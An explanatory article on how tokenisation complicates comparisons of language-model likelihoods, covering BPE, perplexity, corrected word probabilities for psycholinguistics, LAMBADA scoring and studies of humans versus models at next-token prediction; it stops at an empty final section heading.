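# Tokens and words: how tokenisation affects likelihood comparisons between language models

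## How language models assign probability to text

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable pieces of text are. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store text). A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and joins tokens back into text.

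Researchers use these probabilities to compare models, because a model that gives real text a higher probability predicts it better. They also use them to find a model's answer to a question, by checking which of several candidate answers gets the highest probability. Tokenisation complicates both uses. Many models have their own tokenisers, which split the same sentence in different places and into different numbers of tokens, so per-token figures are not directly comparable between models.

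### Why tokens are usually pieces of words

A model that predicts words needs a list of them, and no list is complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that neural translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. They looked at 100 German words outside the 50,000 most frequent in their training text. Of these, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a translator could have worked out most of the 100 from their parts. A word-level model has no access to those parts and cannot give an unlisted word its own probability. At best, it can give a probability to a catch-all symbol for "unknown word".

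The other extreme is to use bytes as tokens. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, represents each character with one to four bytes, so a vocabulary of 256 byte values covers every possible string. But it also makes sequences longer. In an example from *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026), the Danish word for "children", *børn*, takes five bytes, and the three Chinese characters for the same word take nine. A byte-level model has to predict each of these bytes. As Sennrich and colleagues pointed out, longer sequences also increase the distance over which a network has to carry information.

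Subword tokenisation is a compromise in which frequent words get a token of their own and rare words break into shorter pieces that the vocabulary contains.

### Byte pair encoding

Most current models use vocabularies built with byte pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Van der Goot collected the tokenisers of the 500 most downloaded models on a large model-sharing site in November 2025 and found that BPE was the most common type. Every model with a parameter count such as "7B" in its name, a sign of a recent text-generating model, used BPE.

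The method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a toy text in which *low* occurs five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Their version also adds an end-of-word mark, which makes little difference here. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters that occur in these words. The pair *e* + *s* occurs in every *newest* and every *widest*, nine times in all, so it merges first. (The pair *s* + *t* is just as frequent; the tie goes to the pair that comes first in the text.)

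| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

After seven merges the vocabulary has 17 entries. *Low* and *newest* are now single tokens, *lower* is *low* + *e* + *r*, and *widest* is *w* + *i* + *d* + *est*. A real tokeniser keeps merging until its vocabulary reaches the size its developers chose.

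To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the order it learned them, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) describes. For example, the word *lowest* does not appear in the toy text. The first two merges turn *l o w e s t* into *l o w est*, and the next two produce *low est*. No later merge applies, so the word becomes two tokens.

Because the merges and their order are fixed, a given string always produces the same token sequence, called its canonical tokenisation. The canonical tokenisation of *newest* is the single token *newest*, even though *new* + *est* spells the same word.

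Many tokenisers start from the 256 byte values rather than from letters, so they can encode any string. Tokenisers also usually attach the space between two words to the front of the second word, so " low", with its space, is a different vocabulary entry from "low".

### Larger vocabularies, and tokens that cross spaces

Vocabularies have grown about fivefold since 2019. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 50,257 tokens, according to documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000, according to *AdaptBPE* (2026). *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) gives 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 248,044 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 262,000. The rise was not steady, since BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, already had 250,880.

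A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens for the same text, and so less computation, but the model must store a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. This matters less in larger models. Embeddings make up 30% of the parameters in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has about 1 billion, and about 5% in the largest, which has 27 billion. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) justifies a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens for a Korean-English model with 102 billion parameters on the grounds that embeddings add a negligible amount to a model of that size.

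Adding tokens to an ordinary BPE vocabulary brings diminishing returns, though, because BPE does not merge across word boundaries. It first splits the text into chunks that roughly correspond to words, and every token has to fit inside one chunk. Schmidt and colleagues cite a finding that 75 to 90% of these chunks end up as single tokens after training, which leaves little to compress. The tokeniser in *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) first learns ordinary subwords, then merges across word boundaries, so that common phrases can become tokens. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with their BPE tokeniser and 7 with SuperBPE. On a larger sample of text, with 200,000 tokens in each vocabulary, BPE averaged 4.45 bytes per token and SuperBPE 6.63. Ordinary BPE could not have exceeded 4.68 on that text at any vocabulary size, because that was the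 average length of a word.

Later tokenisers differ on whether a token may span more than one word. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new Japanese model whose tokeniser uses Unigram, a rival to BPE, and keeps the older rule that no token may cross a space. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokeniser that allows multi-word tokens and needs 6% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on English text, with the same vocabulary size. Vocabulary size alone therefore doesn't determine how many tokens a text will become.

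### From the next token to a whole string

At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1. Gemma 3 computes about 262,000 probabilities at each position, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model has to recompute them at every position because they depend on all the tokens so far.

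The chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into the probability of a sequence. For tokens t₁ to tₙ,

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". If a model using the toy vocabulary gives *low* a probability of 0.1, and gives *est* a probability of 0.2 once *low* is in place, then it gives *low* + *est* a probability of 0.02. The rule is exact and holds for any way of cutting up the text. If there is a prompt, every factor is also conditional on the prompt, and the product is the probability of the continuation.

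An evaluator feeds the model a finished text, which the model need not have written, and looks up the probability the model gave at each position to the token that actually comes next.

The first token needs something before it, and many models use a special marker for the beginning of a text. The Gemma 3 report warns that users have to add this marker explicitly, and leaving it out can change the scores. A more serious problem is that many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Outsiders can therefore calculate the probability of a text mainly for models they can run themselves.

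### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Products of probabilities shrink quickly. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for a computer's usual number format. Evaluators take logarithms instead, which turn the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. Most papers report the negative log-likelihood, or loss, where lower is better.

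The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to 1 bit, 1/4 to 2 bits and 1/1024 to 10 bits. The natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, note that the choice cannot affect a ranking, since changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant. A model's negative log-likelihood in bits is almost exactly the length of the file that an ideal compression program would produce using that model's predictions.

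Longer texts have larger losses, so it is common to report an average. Per-token perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

per-token perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood in nats / number of tokens)

A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* tokens at every step has a per-token perplexity of exactly *k*, so people often describe perplexity as the number of equally likely options a model has at each step.

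Per-token perplexity works well for comparing two models that share a tokeniser. Both have the same number of tokens to predict, so the model with the lower perplexity also gives the text a higher probability. This is not guaranteed when the tokenisers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's per-token perplexity equals the size of its vocabulary, which is 50,257 with GPT-2's tokeniser and about 262,000 with Gemma 3's. The model with GPT-2's tokeniser therefore appears about five times better, although neither model has learned anything.

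### The same string in one token and in two

To see the problem, suppose two models score the string " tokenisation", with its leading space, after the same text. Model A's tokeniser splits it into two tokens, " token" and "isation", while Model B's vocabulary contains it as a single token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.02 and 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the string | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
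| Negative log-likelihood | 5.64 + 1.00 = 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Average per token | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Per-token perplexity | 10 | 100 |

The two models predict this string equally well. (Strictly, 0.01 is the probability of its canonical tokenisation, since other token sequences can spell it too.) Yet model A's per-token perplexity is a tenth of model B's, because model A predicts the word in two steps and model B predicts it in one. Most of the uncertainty lies in the start of the word. After " token", model A assigns "isation" a probability of 0.5, and averaging in this easier prediction lowers its per-token perplexity.

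Per-token perplexity can even rank the worse model first. If model A assigned "isation" a probability of only 0.25, it would assign the whole string a probability of 0.005, half of model B's. Model A's per-token perplexity would rise to about 14, still far below model B's 100.

The same thing happens with whole sentences. By the definition above, per-token perplexity raised to the power of the number of tokens is 1 divided by the probability of the text. If two models give a text the same probability, the one whose tokeniser uses fewer tokens must have the higher per-token perplexity. Suppose that a BPE model and a SuperBPE model both give the Milky Way sentence a loss of 40 bits. The BPE model, which splits it into 13 tokens, has a per-token perplexity of 8.4, while the SuperBPE model, which uses 7, has one of 52.5. Smaller differences between tokenisers can still change perplexity by as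 much as many of the improvements that researchers hope to detect. A saving of 6% in tokens, like that of the multi-word tokeniser over GPT-4o's, turns a per-token perplexity of 10 into 11.6 even though the model predicts the text equally well.

An evaluator can directly compare the probabilities that two models assign to a string, even if the models tokenise it differently, because both probabilities refer to the same event. Average log-probabilities per token are not comparable in this way, because the number of tokens they are divided by depends on the tokeniser. Dividing by a length that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of bytes in the text, avoids this problem.

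## Computing the probability of a word

Researchers, many of them psycholinguists, often need the probability of a word rather than of a token. According to surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, a word takes more effort to read when it is less predictable from the words before it. Surprisal is the negative log-likelihood of a word in its context, so less predictable words have higher surprisal. To test the theory, researchers compute surprisals with a language model and check how well these values predict the time people spend reading each word.

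Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens, as the chain rule suggests, gives the wrong probability for the word in many widely used models. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, independently pointed this out. Much of the recent research on reading had relied on this method.

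### Why multiplying the tokens is not enough

The tokenisers of GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open models in many sizes) mark the start of a word with a token that has a leading space, but they don't mark the end.

Pimentel and Meister use the sentence "She saw the mark" as an example. Suppose that after "She saw the" a model gives the token " mark" a probability of 0.02. This is the total probability of every word whose first token is " mark", including *marker* and *marking*, where the next token is "er" or "ing". The probability of the word *mark* is only part of that 0.02.

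Other tokenisers, such as the version of BPE that Sennrich and colleagues used, mark the ends of words instead. They give the word *mark* a different token from the "mark" that begins *marker*. The word is complete once its end-marked token appears, so the product of its token probabilities is the probability of the word. With a tokeniser that marks word starts, only the next token shows whether the word has ended.

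### The correction

The probability of a word in context is a ratio. On top is the probability that a text begins with the context followed by the word, and on the bottom is the probability that it begins with the context alone. In both cases the last word has to be complete, which means that the next token must start a new word or the text must end. Let B(x) be the probability that this happens after x. Then

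top = p(context tokens) × p(word's tokens | context) × B(context + word)

bottom = p(context tokens) × B(context)

The probability of the context tokens cancels, which leaves Pimentel and Meister's correction:

p(word | context) = p(word's tokens | context) × B(context + word) / B(context)

B is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that can start a new word, plus the probability that the text ends.

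Suppose that after "She saw the mark" the model gives a total of 0.25 to tokens that continue the word and 0.75 to everything else. After "She saw the", it gives 0.05 to tokens that would turn *the* into a longer word, and 0.95 to everything else. The probability of *mark* is then

0.02 × 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.0158

and its surprisal rises from 5.64 to 5.98 bits. Multiplying by 0.75 removes *marker*, *marking* and the rest. Dividing by 0.95 takes account of the fact that *the* is known to be a complete word, which rules out 5% of what the model considered possible.

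The correction needs no extra runs of the model when it scores a running text, because the model already computes a probability for every token at every position. It also has almost no effect on the probability of the text as a whole, so perplexity hardly changes, as Oh and Schuler note. Each boundary probability multiplies one word's probability and divides the next word's, so all of them cancel except those at the two ends. The correction does change how the text's total surprisal is divided among neighbouring words.

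### Word probabilities that add up to more than one

Oh and Schuler prove that the uncorrected method can give the possible next words probabilities that sum to more than 1. Suppose a model is certain that the next token is " mat" and that the token after it is "ron". The uncorrected probability of *mat* is 1, and that of *matron* is 1 × 1 = 1. These sum to 2, although only one of the two can be the next word.

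Less extreme cases show the same fault. Suppose a model gives " mat" a probability of 0.01 after "I was a", and then gives "ron" 0.9 and the start of a new word 0.1. The uncorrected method gives *mat* 0.01 and *matron* 0.009. It can never rank *matron* higher, however much better the word fits, because its probability is that of " mat" multiplied by a number no greater than 1. After the correction, *mat* has about 0.001 and *matron* still has about 0.009, which add up to the 0.01 the model gave to " mat".

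The uncorrected method also assigns some surprisal to the wrong word. In "I was a mat in France", the token " in" competes with "ron", so its probability is at most 0.1 and its surprisal at least 3.3 bits. Part of the surprisal that belongs to the unexpected word *mat* is therefore counted towards *in*. Oh and Schuler show this with surprisals from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

Their remedy uses the same formula as Pimentel and Meister's. They call it whitespace-trailing decoding because it counts the space before each word as the end of the previous word. They also prove that the corrected probabilities add up to 1. After a word's first token, the next token either starts a new word, in which case the word had one token, or continues the current one. The same two options follow each further token. These cases exclude one another and cover every way the word can end.

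### First words, last words and punctuation

The first word of a text usually has no space before it, so GPT-2's tokeniser produces "She" there and " She" elsewhere. For the first word, Pimentel and Meister therefore divide by the probability that the text starts with a token that has no leading space, rather than by the probability of a token that has one.

Researchers differ on whether to use the special beginning marker here. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), which tests whether surprisal tracks how novel people find a metaphor, puts it before each sentence. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) leaves it out, on the grounds that it can lead a model to misread the start of a sentence.

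The last word of a text is easy to handle if the tokeniser marks word starts, because B already includes the end of the text. It is harder to handle if the tokeniser marks word ends. Several such tokenisers leave out the mark when no space follows a word, as happens before punctuation and at the end of a text. The same word then has two forms, and its probability is the sum of two parts. If the marked form of *mark* has a probability of 0.015, and the unmarked form has a probability of 0.004 and is followed by punctuation or the end of the text a fifth of the time, the total is 0.015 + 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0158.

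All these calculations depend on what counts as a word. Suppose the 0.75 in the earlier example consists of 0.55 for tokens with a leading space and 0.20 for punctuation and the end of the text, with punctuation making up nearly all of the 0.20. If punctuation ends a word, *mark* has a probability of 0.0158. If a word is any string between two spaces, "mark," with its comma is a different word from "mark", and the probability of *mark* falls to about 0.0116. Researchers also have to decide whether *word's* is one word or two. Pimentel and Meister's formula works with either choice, provided the set of word-starting tokens matches that choice.

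In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) object that no fixed set of tokens can match the way people divide text. A comma separates words in "end, he said" but is part of the number in "1,000", and an apostrophe has different roles in *don't* and *cat's*. They add that the formalism in both 2024 papers treats *Hale* at the start of a sentence and *Hale* in the middle as two different words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the division can be ambiguous. In their example, the same string can be about auctioning ping-pong balls or selling ping-pong paddles, depending on where the words are divided.

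Their own method divides text into words using rules that can look at the surrounding characters, then adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce a given word. The extra precision slows the computation. On GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, the method processed about 200 symbols per second with rules that split only at spaces, but 12 with a full set of English rules.

### What the correction changed

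Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier reading-time studies with four GPT-2 and seven Pythia models. They used four English datasets. In Brown and Natural Stories, people pressed a button to reveal each word, while Dundee and Provo record eye movements. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicts reading times from properties such as word length and frequency, and measured how much the regression's log-likelihood improved when they added surprisal. The table gives this improvement before and after the correction for the smallest and largest model of each family.

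| Model | Brown | Natural Stories | Provo | Dundee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.24 → 5.25 | 4.33 → 4.35 | 3.47 → 3.63 | 1.06 → 1.07 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.20 → 4.23 | 3.25 → 3.28 | 2.90 → 3.09 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Pythia 70M | 4.69 → 4.70 | 4.79 → 4.86 | 3.59 → 3.69 | 1.18 → 1.19 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.46 → 3.51 | 2.45 → 2.47 | 2.19 → 2.36 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

The gains are small, at 3 to 8% on Provo and at most about 1.5% on the other datasets. Only 3 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain on their own, but all 44 changed in the same direction, and with the models pooled the gain was significant on every dataset. Pimentel and Meister report the same pattern in seven other languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish. Within each family, the larger models still predict reading times less well, a rather surprising result that earlier work had also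 found.

Pimentel and Meister also re-examined why some words are longer than others. In 1935 Zipf proposed that frequent words are short because speakers try to keep their utterances short. Later researchers proposed that a word's length depends on its average surprisal, which would let speakers convey information more efficiently. Using Pythia models and about 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, they found that the correction weakened the correlation between word length and the surprisal-based measures. Frequency remained the best predictor of length, as Pimentel and other colleagues had concluded in 2023.

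Oh and Schuler found larger effects in sentences that mislead the reader, such as "After the guests left the room turned quiet". Readers tend to take *the room* as what the guests left, and slow down when *turned* shows that this is wrong. A comma after *left* prevents the confusion. The researchers used almost a million reading times to work out how many milliseconds a given amount of surprisal adds. They then used GPT-2 models to predict the slowdown in 24 sentences that 2,000 people had read.

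In the version without a comma after *left*, the models give a high probability to a comma after *room*, so the space before *turned* is improbable. The correction moves the surprisal of that space from *turned* to *room*. As a result, the predicted slowdown shrank on the two words after *turned*, and the decrease was significant in all but one comparison. Earlier studies had found that language models predict a much smaller slowdown than people show, and the correction widens this gap.

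The same paper also tested the correction on ordinary reading, and its result conflicts with Pimentel and Meister's. Corrected surprisals from Pythia models fitted reading times in Natural Stories and Dundee less well than uncorrected ones, especially for models early in training. Oh and Schuler suggest that the results differ because the two studies' regressions controlled for different things. Pimentel and Meister also averaged each word's reading time over all readers, while Oh and Schuler modelled individual readers. The correction therefore has no reliable effect on fit, so fit is not evidence for or against it. The argument for the correction is mathematical. Both studies still found the main patterns from earlier work, including the poorer fit of larger models.

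### Where the space belongs

Several later studies have adopted the correction, including *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), which applied it to brain scans. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* notes that the correction reduces GPT-2's longest possible context from 1,024 tokens to 1,023, because computing the boundary after a word uses one token.

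The main dispute is whether to count the space before a word or the space after it as part of the word. Oh and Schuler argue that people who reveal a text one word at a time can see that *mat* is complete, so a model of their reading should not leave *matron* possible. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, reply that these readers know just as well that a space came before the word, so this is no reason to count only one of the spaces. Eye-tracking researchers have traditionally counted the space before a word as part of it. Some datasets assign half of the gap on the screen to each neighbouring word, which is impossible with a single character. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the choice is an empirical question and that neither option is incorrect.

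However, this reply doesn't make the uncorrected probabilities valid. Kiegeland and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, distinguish between which word the space belongs to and how to tell that a word has ended. They imagine a language with only two words, *a* and *ab*, each with a probability of 1/2. If nothing marks the end of a word, *a* gets a probability of 1, because both words begin with it. English has many such pairs, including *in* and *into*. Their method adds a separate end marker to every word, after which the space can be counted with either the word before it or the word after it.

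They tried both options with GPT-2 Small and the eye movements of 46 people reading 12 short English texts. Surprisal significantly improved predictions of how long a reader's first look at a word lasted when the space was at the end of the preceding word, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when the space was at the front of the word. For the total time spent on a word, the two options did almost equally well. Kiegeland and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because moving the space also changes which looks count towards which word.

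Giulianelli and colleagues prefer to convert the model's predictions into probabilities of characters, which lets them score any stretch of text. In one eye-tracking dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was about twice as good as the surprisal of the whole word at predicting whether readers would skip it. Pimentel and Meister see the two approaches as complementary. The probability of the word *compute* is the sum of the probabilities of the characters "compute" followed by each character that can end the word, which includes a full stop as well as a space.

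Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that every model's probabilities reflect its own assumptions about language, so researchers should not treat surprisals from different models as interchangeable. Converting tokens to words correctly would not resolve this objection.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest word

The most probable next token does not always begin the most probable next word. Suppose that a model's two most probable next tokens are " un", with probability 0.10, and " the", with 0.08. If ten words split the probability of " un" equally, each has a probability of 0.01. The token " the" is almost always a complete word, so *the* has a probability of nearly 0.08, about eight times that of any of the ten. A program that always picks the most probable token would still choose " un" and produce one of the less probable words.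 Comparisons between a model's top guess and people's guesses therefore need to use whole words for both.

The same problem affects measures of how uncertain a model is about the next word. The usual measure is entropy, the average surprisal of everything that could come next. Because the number of possible words is unlimited, researchers have often computed the entropy of the first token instead, which is never higher than the entropy of the whole word. In the example, " un" contributes 0.33 bits to the entropy if it counts as one outcome and 0.66 bits if it counts as ten words.

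Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, compared the two measures using GPT-2 Small. To estimate word entropy at each position in a text, they had the model generate 512 possible next words, adding tokens until a new word began, and averaged their surprisals. Word entropy was consistently higher than first-token entropy. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives consist of several tokens. First-token entropy therefore underestimates the model's uncertainty about the next word, and by different proportions at different positions.

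The choice between first-token entropy and word entropy also affected predictions of reading times. When Clark and colleagues added entropy to a regression for Natural Stories, the log-likelihood rose by 29 with first-token entropy and by 72 with word entropy. On Brown, it rose by 1.4 and 7.9 respectively. The eye-tracking results were small and mixed, and first-token entropy did better on most of them. Clark and colleagues expect less distortion from models with larger vocabularies, in which more words are single tokens.

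## Comparing predictors by their guess at the next word or token

Another way to compare predictors is to count how often their best guess is right. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions in a text at which the model's most probable token is the one that comes next. It depends only on which token ranks first, so a correct token counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. People can take the same test because it requires only a guess, rather than a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, which nobody could write down.

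### Why accuracy per token depends on the tokeniser

Top-1 accuracy has the same weakness as per-token perplexity, because a tokeniser that splits words more finely adds later pieces of words to the test, and these are easy to guess.

Splitting words into pieces can raise a model's accuracy without making it better at guessing words. Suppose that models A and B would guess the same 40 words correctly in a text of 100 words. Model B's tokeniser keeps every word whole, so its accuracy is 40%. Model A's tokeniser splits 20 hard words in two, which makes 120 tokens. Both models guess only 4 of these 20 words, but the evaluator gives model A the correct first piece before it guesses the second. If model A gets 4 of the first pieces and 18 of the second pieces right, along with 36 whole words, its total is 36 + 4 + 18 = 58 out of 120, or 48%.

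Tokens that span several words can instead lower the score. If "by the way" is a single token, a model can get only one point for the phrase, rather than the three possible with an ordinary tokeniser.

A fair test uses the same target words for every model. Each model generates tokens until it has completed a word, and the guess is correct only if that word matches the target exactly. If generation stopped after the first token, " mark" would count as a correct guess for *mark* even if the model would have continued the word to *marker*.

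### LAMBADA: guessing the last word of a passage

LAMBADA is a well-known test of this kind, in which the task is to guess the last word of a passage. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels. In one passage, a crowd dances to a lively jig, and the final sentence is "Aside from writing, I 've always loved" with the last word, *dancing*, removed.

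The researchers wanted words that people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the full text and ten others, with three guesses each, all failed when they saw only the last sentence. About one candidate in 25 passed.

A new reader would probably score below 100% on the selected passages, because some must have got through by luck. The first reader was right on only about 15% of the candidates, and the second reader missed roughly four in ten of the words that the first had guessed.

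The best of the 2016 language models got only 0.1% of the last words right, although some of these models guessed about a fifth in unselected passages from the same novels. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage did better, at 7.3%, because almost half of the answers are names. Scores were low partly because Paperno and colleagues had removed every passage whose last word was fairly easy for any of four simple language models to guess. The tested models' vocabulary of 60,000 words also left out about 5% of the answers.

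Later scores depended heavily on how researchers ran the test. The table shows some historical results. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported the GPT-2 scores, and OpenAI published the GPT-3 scores in 2020. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts.

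| Model | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | Any word allowed | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, largest | Common words banned | 63.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | No examples | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | One example with a blank to fill | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, largest | Several examples with a blank to fill | 86.4% |
| T0 | Official text, with a blank to fill | 27.8% |
| T0 | GPT-3's version of the text, with a blank to fill | 40.5% |

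The answer has to be a single word that ends the sentence, but a language model does not apply this rule when it predicts the next word. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong guesses could continue the sentence but not finish it. After "I've always loved", for example, *the* is a sensible next word but cannot end the sentence. They approximated the rule by banning very common words as answers, which raised the score by more than 10 percentage points without changing the model.

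OpenAI used examples to show GPT-3 that it had to supply exactly one word. The prompt contained several passages, each ending in a blank followed by the answer. This helped the largest model but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. Models of every size did worse with a single example than with none.

Text formatting also affects scores. The official version of LAMBADA is in lower case and puts spaces around punctuation and within contractions, as in "I 've", while GPT-3's evaluation used ordinary formatting. Switching T0 to ordinary formatting raised its score by almost 13 points. One likely reason is that names rarely appear in lower case in training data, and a tokeniser may also split them differently. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) also reports that choices about spaces and punctuation made a very large difference.

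These choices can make published scores hard to reproduce. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, david5819 reports running the smallest GPT-2 model through a widely used open-source testing program and getting 32.6%, while OpenAI had published 46.0%. The user found no explanation, but the ban on common words probably accounts for much of the gap, because the score OpenAI's table gives for the largest model is the one with the ban in place.

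### People and models guessing the next token

LAMBADA is a poor guide to ordinary text because its creators chose passages that were difficult in a particular way. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on ordinary web pages. The 60 participants earned $30 an hour and were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and members of a Facebook group. A website showed each participant the start of a text. The participant guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it.

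The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with only 125 million parameters, did better than every player. A few hours of practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

The models may have seen some of these pages in training, but memorisation probably explains little of the gap. Shlegeris and colleagues tested three of the models on text from their training data and on similar text outside it. Each model's accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

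Tokenisation is a more serious concern. The models all used GPT-2's tokeniser, so they could be compared with one another on equal terms, but the players had never learned how it splits text. Although the website accepted only valid tokens, a player who had the right word in mind could still lose the point by choosing the wrong first piece.

To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, which they identified as tokens that had a leading space, contained only letters, and came before another token with a leading space. The gap between people and models was considerably narrower on these tokens, which made up 62% of the total. Tokenisation may not be the whole reason, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do, and every word that comes before a comma or full stop. A full word-level test would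 include these words and those that take several tokens.

Studies that asked people for whole words found similar human accuracy. Shlegeris and colleagues report that Goldstein and colleagues (2022) had 50 people predict the words of a podcast. Their combined guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people guessed missing words with 26% accuracy, even though they could also see the words after the gap.

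### Estimating human perplexity from pairs of tokens

Top-1 accuracy may underrate language models, because their training rewards good probabilities for all tokens, not just a good first guess. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to estimate people's perplexity. They showed 54 people the start of a text and two candidate tokens, one of which came next in the text. Participants rated how likely each candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven values between 1% and 99%. They made 1,640 comparisons in total.

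An answer of 80% for one token means that the player considers it four times as likely as the other. Enough ratios of this kind determine the probability of the true token. If h(x) is the probability that people give to token x, then

h(true token) = 1 / (sum over all tokens x of h(x) / h(true token))

For example, suppose the true token is " mat", and people consider " rug" twice as likely, " sofa" equally likely and everything else impossible. The sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so " mat" has a probability of 1/4.

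A complete sum would take about 50,000 questions for each position. The researchers instead drew roughly ten alternatives per text from GPT-2 Small, so that most were plausible. They divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 gave the alternative, because GPT-2 draws likely tokens more often.

Taking the alternatives from a model creates another problem, because a player who could not tell GPT-2's tokens from real ones would have reason to answer 50% every time. Those answers could not be used to estimate the player's own probabilities. The scoring rule removes this incentive by weighting the reward. If a token x is real, the player's reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave it, multiplied by g(x), the probability that GPT-2 gave it.

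For two candidates x and y, the chance that x is real and y came from GPT-2 is proportional to h(x) × g(y). Multiplying by g(x) gives x a weight of h(x) × g(x) × g(y) in the player's expected reward. Similarly, y has a weight of h(y) × g(x) × g(y). The common factor g(x) × g(y) cancels, so the best answer for x is h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player believes about GPT-2.

The estimated human perplexity per token was higher than that of GPT-2 Small, even when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. The estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. The method uses so few alternatives that it tends to miss some that people consider likely, which makes human perplexity look too low. But people are bad at expressing fine differences in probability, some players found the scoring rule confusing, and the interface allowed only eleven answers, all of which make human perplexity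 look too high. The method also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind.

Roger later wrote that the original results were slightly overstated. Further analysis during peer review showed him that trouble with tokenisation was a big reason for people's low accuracy. He became less sure how people compare with GPT-2 Small, but remained confident that they do much worse than the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

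### Whether the game measures skill at language

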